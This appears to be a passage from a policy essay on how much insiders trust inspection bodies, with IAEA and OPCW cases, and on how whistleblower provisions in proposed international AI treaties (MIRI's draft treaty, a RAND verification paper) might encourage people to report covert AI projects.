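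North Korea's main stated reason for ending the freeze was that the United States had suspended the fuel oil promised under the 1994 deal, not that the IAEA had asked questions. Still, the episode suggests that a state can answer an accusation by leaving the treaty or expelling the inspectors, a possibility that workplace studies rarely have to consider. An insider might therefore reasonably fear that a report would make the wrong less likely to be corrected. In the formula, D would then be negative, and even an insider with perfect protection would need a strong sense of duty to report.

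### Inspections that only a state can request

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection. No member had ever done so, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any member requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged use of chemical weapons.

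The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation on their own initiative. The Director-General reminded member states of this in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), adding that only member states could take decisive action on a credible allegation. A chemist who gave the staff convincing evidence of a secret nerve agent plant would therefore still need a government to take up her case. Whether she expected her report to work would depend partly on whether she thought some government would be willing to accuse another.

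A potential whistleblower shouldn't read too much into the lack of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW, states have instead requested other kinds of missions, which its teams have carried out in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Governments may also never have had enough evidence to risk requesting a challenge inspection. Some lawyers think governments have passed up good opportunities. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

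Even if a state did request an inspection, practical problems could slow the inspectors down. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspection teams could enter the country, and the OPCW had no record of which radio frequencies teams could use in 107 of them. Most inspectors can serve for only seven years, which makes it hard to keep experienced people, though the OPCW has recently been allowed to rehire some. These problems limit the OPCW's ability to inspect, and member states could fix many of them at very little cost.

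The war in Ukraine shows how an inspection body's ability to use insider information can depend on the mandate states give it. At Ukraine's request, OPCW teams made three visits and confirmed that CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans as a weapon of war, was present on the battlefield. The visits didn't determine who had used it. In November 2026, the British government was still asking other members to support an OPCW effort to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). A soldier or chemist with evidence about who had used CS would have had good reason to wonder whether the OPCW could do anything with it.

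### Syria before and after Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. The government of Bashar al-Assad hid others and went on using them. The OPCW suspected this, and its Director-General later said that it had continually told member states over 12 years about the government's obstruction and deception. If a Syrian chemist had told the OPCW only that the declaration was false, this would have added little to what it already believed. The location of a hidden depot would have been much more useful, but inspectors would still have needed the government's cooperation to visit it.

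After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited OPCW inspectors in. In August 2025 the OPCW interviewed experts from the body that had represented Syria under the convention. By March 2026 its staff had also interviewed former chemical weapons experts, visited more than 20 locations and collected over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others, a disarmament official said in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

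The inspectors confirmed in May 2026 that they had found dozens of hidden chemical munitions, and Syria began destroying them in August, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Public accounts also mention samples, site visits and more than 100,000 government documents, so it's unclear how much the insiders contributed to the discovery.

The experts may have started talking because they came to believe that the OPCW could act, but the change of government altered much else too. The people who could have punished them for talking had lost power, so the experts had less to fear. Inspectors came to them with questions, so they didn't have to start a complaint themselves. Their new government wanted them to cooperate, and some may have hoped to avoid blame for their own part in the programme. The Syrian case shows that an inspection body can learn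 a great deal from insiders when it has access and the government's support. It can't show whether the experts had kept quiet because they feared punishment or because they thought reporting was futile, and some may have talked in secret before 2024.

The table sets the Syrian and North Korean cases side by side.

| Case | Source of the information | Response | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–94 | The IAEA's own analysis | Special inspection request, then referral to the Security Council | Declared reactors frozen for about eight years, original declaration never verified |
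| North Korea, 2002 | Announcement by the United States | IAEA questions and a board resolution | None by January 2003, and inspectors expelled |
| Syria under Assad, from 2013 | OPCW assessments | Repeated reports to member states | Declared weapons destroyed, others hidden and used |
| Syria after Assad | Former experts, documents and site visits | Inspections with the new government's help | Destruction of hidden munitions under way in 2026 |

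The inspection bodies were willing to act in every case in the table, but what they achieved depended mostly on the government that controlled the sites. Funding also matters. In October 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, warned that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, might force it to cut core activities, including its work in Syria. A potential reporter who judged the OPCW only by its willingness to act would overestimate what it could do.

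### What insiders expected

None of this shows what potential reporters believed. In 1992, an engineer at North Korea's reactor could not have based her expectations on past IAEA special inspections over undeclared material, because the agency had never requested one. After North Korea refused such an inspection in 1993, she might not have heard about the refusal, or might have heard only her government's version.

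An inspection body that protects its sources may credit an insider's discovery to routine analysis, which hides cases where reporting worked. People who knew about a violation and told nobody are even harder to study than they are in a company, where a researcher can survey the whole staff.

The best-known disclosures can also mislead because the insider may have had no suitable body to report to. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA couldn't have demanded access to the plant where he had worked. His choice of the press is therefore poor evidence that he thought inspectors were unwilling to act. Rotblat cites Vanunu's long prison sentence as an example of states punishing people who put humanity before national law. Other insiders could conclude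 from his punishment that disclosure is dangerous, whatever they think of the recipient.

Rotblat suggested repeating the 1958 poll, this time including the countries of the former Soviet Union and states that wanted nuclear weapons. Pollsters could also use a new version to test perceived efficacy. They could tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that inspectors had recently got into a suspected site, tell the other half that a government had turned the inspectors away, and then ask everyone whether they would report their own government. With 1,000 people in each half, they could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. They would also need to ask what punishment people expected, in case the story about the inspectors changed that too. People would still only be saying what they intended to do, and most of them would have no secrets to tell. Scientists and engineers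 made up only 1.4 percent of Evan's sample, so researchers would have to recruit them separately.

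## Disclosure of covert AI work under an international agreement

An engineer who learned of a secret government AI project in December 2026 would have no international inspectors to tell. States have not agreed to limit AI development, and there is no public sign of a body that would check such limits. Several researchers have proposed such a body, and their proposals describe what insiders would get for coming forward.

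In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel is for governments to warn each other, so an insider couldn't use it. Public statements didn't say who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

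Later that month, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from their talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

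More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris expects a disaster to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal instead, and says the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. If he is right about the technology, verifying a sudden deal would depend heavily on people.

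Nobody has ever reported covert work to a body that verifies an international AI agreement, so any claim about how AI insiders would treat such a body is inferred from workplaces, city services and older arms control.

### What the proposals offer insiders

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps that the chips perform) and research that would bring superintelligence closer. A technical body would check compliance under an Executive Council initially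 made up of those two countries.

Article X of the draft would protect people who, in good faith, give the coalition or a member state credible information about a violation, such as hidden chips, an undeclared data centre or banned research. It would cover employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. States could not punish them, no contract could stop them from reporting, and they could report anonymously. Member states would offer them asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues also considered rewards but noted that these might look like paying citizens to defect.

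In the earlier formula, nearly all of this reduces the expected loss from retaliation. According to its notes, Article X aims to make reporting "safer and less costly". The notes also say that some insiders are expected to want to report because they fear superintelligence themselves, but they don't cover whether those insiders would expect the body to act.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It takes surveillance more seriously than most workplace schemes need to, because a government can film its engineers and tamper with their computers, in which case encrypted messages won't protect them. It therefore proposes that states regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifiers guard. All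 visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell which employees had something to report.

The draft treaty also provides for interviews with researchers, but this provision is weaker because the researchers' home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Few people would accuse their government in front of its own officials.

Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports through training, workplace culture, money and asylum, but they don't list evidence that the verifiers follow up reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" in the executive summary of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They cite strong precedent but don't say what insiders would have to believe. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of such programmes unclear, since it depends on how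 many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. That seems the better judgement, though loyalty is only part of it, because a disloyal engineer who thinks the inspectors are useless may also keep quiet.

Many insiders would have a suspicion rather than proof, so it matters how each proposal handles ambiguous signs. Under Article X, the Council could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Baker and colleagues describe a scale of responses, from a request for clarification, through closer and more intrusive checks, to switching off chips during the investigation. They also mention partial penalties. If the body published such a scale and kept to it, an engineer with incomplete evidence could at least expect a first step. As written, the scale lists options for the verifiers but doesn't commit them to acting on a report.

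Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study, but the draft treaty includes several enforcement measures. The Council could order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb a project.

### Whether the body could check the evidence

All respondents to the AIWI survey doubted that their government would understand their concerns and act on them. A specialist body should do better, but this is a guess, because no such body exists yet.

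Its experts would also need evidence to examine. Baker and colleagues would let employees disclose only limited information, and would bar them from handing over models, data or code except through a system that keeps the contents confidential. This protects trade secrets and makes states more likely to accept the scheme, but a reporter would provide a lead rather than proof.

One of their ideas partly solves this. During a visit, an employee could privately read what her employer had declared about her own work. Suppose the declaration says that a group of chips was used in March to answer customers' questions, but she knows it was used to train a new model. She can then give the verifiers a specific discrepancy to pursue without carrying anything out of the building.

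This wouldn't work for a data centre that the state never declared. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers among the people who might know about one. In the military base survey, people with more influence over the problem were much more likely to have reported it. If the same holds here, an electrician who notices a strange power supply may doubt that nuclear-style inspectors will listen to her, even though she has the information they need. Banned research raises the opposite problem, because only a few specialists may be able to tell a forbidden training method from a permitted one.

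### Whether it would confront a powerful state

Under Article X, a challenge inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council. Read literally, this would let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. An engineer in either country could reasonably conclude that her report would not lead to an inspection unless the government she was accusing agreed to one.

The auditors in Taylor and Curtis's study were more willing to report a superior if their firm had responded strongly to an earlier case. A treaty body is very different from an audit firm, but if the same holds there, insiders in a powerful country would want evidence that it had acted against a powerful country before. They would learn little from dozens of inspections in small states. A different voting rule might raise their confidence more than any amount of publicity. For example, an inspection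 could go ahead unless a large majority objected, with the accused state excluded from the vote.

Another rule in Article X affects both hope and fear. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The article also requires it to protect reporters' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. Removing a name may not be enough, because the contents of a report on a project that 30 people know about can identify its source. A Chinese engineer who used the body's channel would therefore be sending Beijing a description of what she knew.

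Her report would also go to Washington, so the body couldn't bury it. If she trusts the rival government to protest, the rule raises perceived efficacy, but it also makes her more likely to be exposed. Article X also protects people who report to a member state, so she could get the benefit with less risk of exposure by going straight to the rival government. But it would then be easier to accuse her of spying.

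### Whether it could get in before the work moved

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should catch a lorry full of chips, but it would not stop someone from deleting records or sending a finished model elsewhere over a network.

A rough calculation shows that there may be little time. Baker and colleagues put the top speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The calculation assumes that a secret project gets half that speed from each chip.

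| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years |
| 1,000 | About 12 days |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours |

Under the draft treaty, a state has five days to explain itself when another raises a concern. If the Council then took a week to decide (Article X sets no deadline) and opening the site took another day, 13 days would have passed, and the project with 1,000 chips would have finished its run. States could save five days by asking for an inspection at once, but the run would still be two-thirds complete when the site opened.

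Late access can still be worthwhile, because inspectors could seize the chips and a project will rarely stop at one run. But the calculation suggests that a report would achieve most during the months when someone is buying chips and fitting out a building, and few people can be sure then that anything is wrong. An insider may therefore no longer expect a report to help by the time she is certain.

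### Whether the work would stay stopped

Hiding chips is probably the violation that inspectors could correct most permanently. According to Scher and colleagues, one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the treaty would track new production. A state that lost a secret cluster would therefore struggle to replace it.

If a small team finds a way to train powerful models on far fewer chips, the researchers will still know the method after their laboratory is closed, and their government can set them up somewhere else. Scher and colleagues accept that projects like this might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Someone who knows about banned research therefore has less reason to expect a report to bring a lasting correction than someone who knows about hidden chips, which can be confiscated. The workplace studies contain almost no evidence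 on this point.

The draft's harsher remedies could also deter people from reporting. An engineer might badly want her project stopped but not want foreign aircraft to bomb a building full of her colleagues, and she might fear that her accusation would start a war. More force makes the body better able to stop the work, but an insider may value that result less. A threat meant to reassure other states could therefore keep them from getting the information they need.

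### Two hundred insiders

Large AI projects have many potential reporters. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A covert project would presumably keep its numbers down, so suppose that 200 people know about one. If p is the chance that each of them reports, and they decide independently, then

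chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

The table also gives the chance of two or more reports, which matters if the body won't act on one person's word.

| Each insider's chance of reporting | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 26% |
| 1% | 87% | 60% |
| Even chance that all have 1% or all have 0% | 43% | 30% |

Even if a government vetted its staff so well that 199 out of 200 would never talk, the secret could still be more likely to get out than not. Raising each person's chance of reporting from 0.1 to 0.5 percent adds 45 percentage points to the chance that someone reports, but no survey could detect such a small change in individual behaviour.

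In the last row, the average chance is still 0.5 percent, but the insiders share one opinion of the body, good or bad, and the chance of a report falls from 63 to 43 percent. (Two or more reports become slightly more likely, because reports now tend to arrive together or not at all.)

Disagreement among the insiders is harmless by comparison. If 100 of them each have a 1 percent chance of reporting and the other 100 have none, the chance of at least one report is still 63 percent. Events that change everyone's mind at once do the damage. After a widely reported inspection in which a government turned the inspectors away and nothing followed, a body with thousands of potential sources around the world could lose most of them in a week.

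The calculation does not account for the temptation, described earlier, to let somebody else report. If each of the other 199 people has a 1 percent chance of reporting, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of them will. Insiders who counted on this would report less often, so the figures in the table would be too high.

The number of insiders may also shrink. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of the engineering, leaving managers, builders and maintenance staff. If 20 insiders each have a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 18 percent, the same as for 200 insiders at 0.1 percent each. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour from its models, but it would need people to do so, and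 they could disclose it.

### What could make a report look worthwhile

Suppose an engineer sees a 70 percent chance that the body would confirm her evidence, a 10 percent chance that it would then confront her government, a 50 percent chance that inspectors would get in before the project hid the work, and a 60 percent chance that the work would stay stopped. Multiplying these gives her report about a 2 percent chance of working. Better technical staff might raise the 70 percent to 90, which would bring the overall chance to just under 3 percent. A voting rule that stops the accused state from blocking inspections might instead raise the 10 percent to 50, which would bring the overall chance above 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why hiring experts may achieve little until the accused state loses its veto over inspections.

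**Automatic follow-up** would deal with the veto most directly. Any report that met a published standard would trigger the next step on Baker and colleagues' scale, with no vote. This would make it much easier to believe that the body would act, but it would also make the system easier to exploit. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Suppose the body gets 200 reports about one country, each naming a different site, and 10 of them are true. If 8 true reports and 19 false ones pass its screening, inspecting 20 of those 27 sites at random would uncover about six violations. If the accused government then arranges 200 more reports, all fabricated and as convincing as the earlier false ones, 47 sites pass the screening and the same 20 inspections uncover about three.

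A violator would also learn from an automatic inspection that somebody had talked, which is the exposure problem described earlier. A request for clarification could more easily pass as routine. Making the early steps automatic and keeping some judgement for the later ones therefore seems sensible, even though insiders would then be less sure what a report would lead to.

**Deadlines** in the draft apply only between states. An accused government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours, but Article X sets no deadline for responding to a person who reports. The body could promise to decide whether to investigate within, say, ten days. It would have to keep that promise nearly every time, because a missed deadline would give insiders a new reason for doubt. Predictable timing might also let the wrongdoer connect an inspection with someone's recent absence or visit.

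Acknowledging reports may have encouraged reporting in Kampala, but an AI insider is in far more danger than a resident reporting rubbish, and a message from foreign inspectors could be used to convict her. She could instead ask about her report in person the next time her employer sent her on a compulsory visit, which would leave no message to intercept. However, if that visit is six months away, she will hear nothing about her report until then.

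**Published statistics** could reassure people who have never reported, but with so few cases they could also expose a source. If the body announced that it had received one report about China in March and confirmed it, the Chinese government would know that someone had informed on it, and when. The body could instead publish totals for all countries over several years, but then an engineer in Shanghai couldn't tell whether it had ever confronted a state like hers. There may be no good way to fix this until the body has handled many cases.

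Reporting to **several recipients** makes action more likely only if they can act separately. If an engineer could report to the body, a rival government and a neutral country, and each independently had a 20 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 49 percent. If all three have to persuade the same Council, the chance stays close to 20 percent. With more recipients, more people would also learn who she was, and a false tip passed on by all three can look like confirmation from three independent sources.

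To discourage invented claims, Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. This is reasonable, but an insider who doubts that inspectors will get into the site must also doubt that she'll be paid, so the reward would mostly attract people who already expected the report to work.

Some promises of protection would depend on the states that insiders have most reason to fear. Under the draft, punishing a reporter would violate the treaty, but penalties follow only if the Executive Council finds a violation, and the government that punished her may sit on the council. A promise of asylum is more believable because another country would grant it, but it helps only if she can get out. The treaty body shouldn't advertise protection that it can't deliver. If it did and even one informant was imprisoned, reporting from that country could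 stop for years.

### When the violator says the body is powerless

A government that runs a covert project also controls much of what its staff hear about the inspectors. It could show them news of every failed inspection and hide news of the successful ones. This would take fewer resources than watching 200 people around the clock, and it would produce the shared pessimism that does the most damage in the table.

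It could also tell them that the project is legal. The draft treaty allows gentler checks for sensitive military sites, so a manager could claim that the treaty body has already approved the work. An engineer who believes this sees no violation to report. One who half believes it may still think her report would tell the inspectors nothing new, which lowers perceived efficacy even if she has great faith in the inspectors.

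The compulsory visits could counter both stories. If a government has to send its engineers to a building it doesn't control, the inspectors clearly have some power, and the engineers can check there whether anyone declared their project. The inspectors could also use the visits to describe past cases without relying on the local press. An obvious way for a government to evade the visits is to leave the covert team off the list. Baker and colleagues propose checking the lists against publications and social media, and point out that anyone sent in place of the real staff could expose the deception. A team recruited straight from university, with no publications, might still go undetected.

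Propaganda also has limits, because staff may wonder why their employer searches their bags and films their desks if nobody could act on what they know. We can't tell from the workplace research whether people under surveillance reason like this or simply become more frightened.

### Insiders who want to warn the world

An engineer who thinks a secret project could cause a catastrophe may want only to warn other countries in time for them to prepare, not to prompt an inspection. She needs a recipient that will believe her and pass the warning on, and she may not care about the Council's voting rules.

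The draft treaty would work fairly well for an insider who wants her warning to get out. The technical body must share what it receives with both the United States and China, and its Director-General may publish details if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. A newspaper could spread the warning faster, but she would not be protected if she told only a journalist, because Article X covers people who inform the coalition or a member state. Baker and colleagues also have private, narrowly defined disclosures in mind. Designers who want her to use the official channel would have to convince her that it won't keep her warning secret, which is an awkward promise to make alongside promises of confidentiality.

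A warning might also backfire. A rival that learns of a covert project could start its own instead of demanding inspections, which would speed up the race the engineer wanted to stop. Insiders who expect this may keep quiet even when they are sure they would be believed.

Some potential reporters mainly want to warn others or to have done their duty, so the body's record of stopping violations won't affect them much. The more such people there are, the weaker the case that expecting a report to stop a violation makes people more likely to report. Nobody knows how many potential reporters have these motives.

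### A test with AI researchers

A survey experiment could show whether the body's willingness and ability to act would matter to the people in question. Researchers would ask AI engineers and scientists to imagine working on a project that their own government had hidden from inspectors. It has to be their own government, because the 1958 poll left room for people to imagine a criminal gang. Each participant would read one of eight versions of the story, which combine three facts at random:

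- The inspectorate took up its last credible report about a powerful country within days, or set it aside.
- Governments have let its inspectors into suspected sites, or have turned them away.
- An earlier informant is living safely abroad, or is in prison.

Participants would then say how likely they were to report and to whom, with options including the inspectorate, a rival government, a journalist and nobody. Next they would estimate the chance that the work would stop if they reported, the chance that it would stop if they didn't, and the chance that they would be punished. These answers would show which beliefs each story had changed. Before reading anything, everyone would say how strong a duty they felt to report and whether they would mainly hope to stop such a project or to warn others about it.

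With 1,600 participants, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points from any one of the three facts. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the study would need to recruit roughly one in 44 of them. It would be harder to test whether the effect of willingness depends on ability. If people multiply the two, a prompt response should raise reporting much more when inspectors can get into sites than when they can't. The same sample could detect only a difference of about 14 points between those two effects, and detecting a 7-point difference would take about 6,400 people.

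Stated intentions predict actions poorly, so researchers should add a version with real money at stake. Small groups could do paid work under a rule that one member secretly breaks. Anyone who noticed could give up part of their pay to report it, and a charity would lose money unless the inspector corrected the violation. Researchers would show each group a different record of how the inspector had handled earlier reports, then count the new reports. Losing a few dollars is far less serious than losing one's freedom, but the study would at least measure whether people report when it costs them something.

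Neither study would reach the people who matter most, because those working on secret projects can't answer questionnaires. Emigrants from the countries concerned are easier to ask, but they may trust foreign institutions more than people who stayed do. The results could still change what a treaty offers. If the inspectors' record made no difference in either study but what happened to the informant did, negotiators would do better to focus on asylum and safe channels than on response times and published results.
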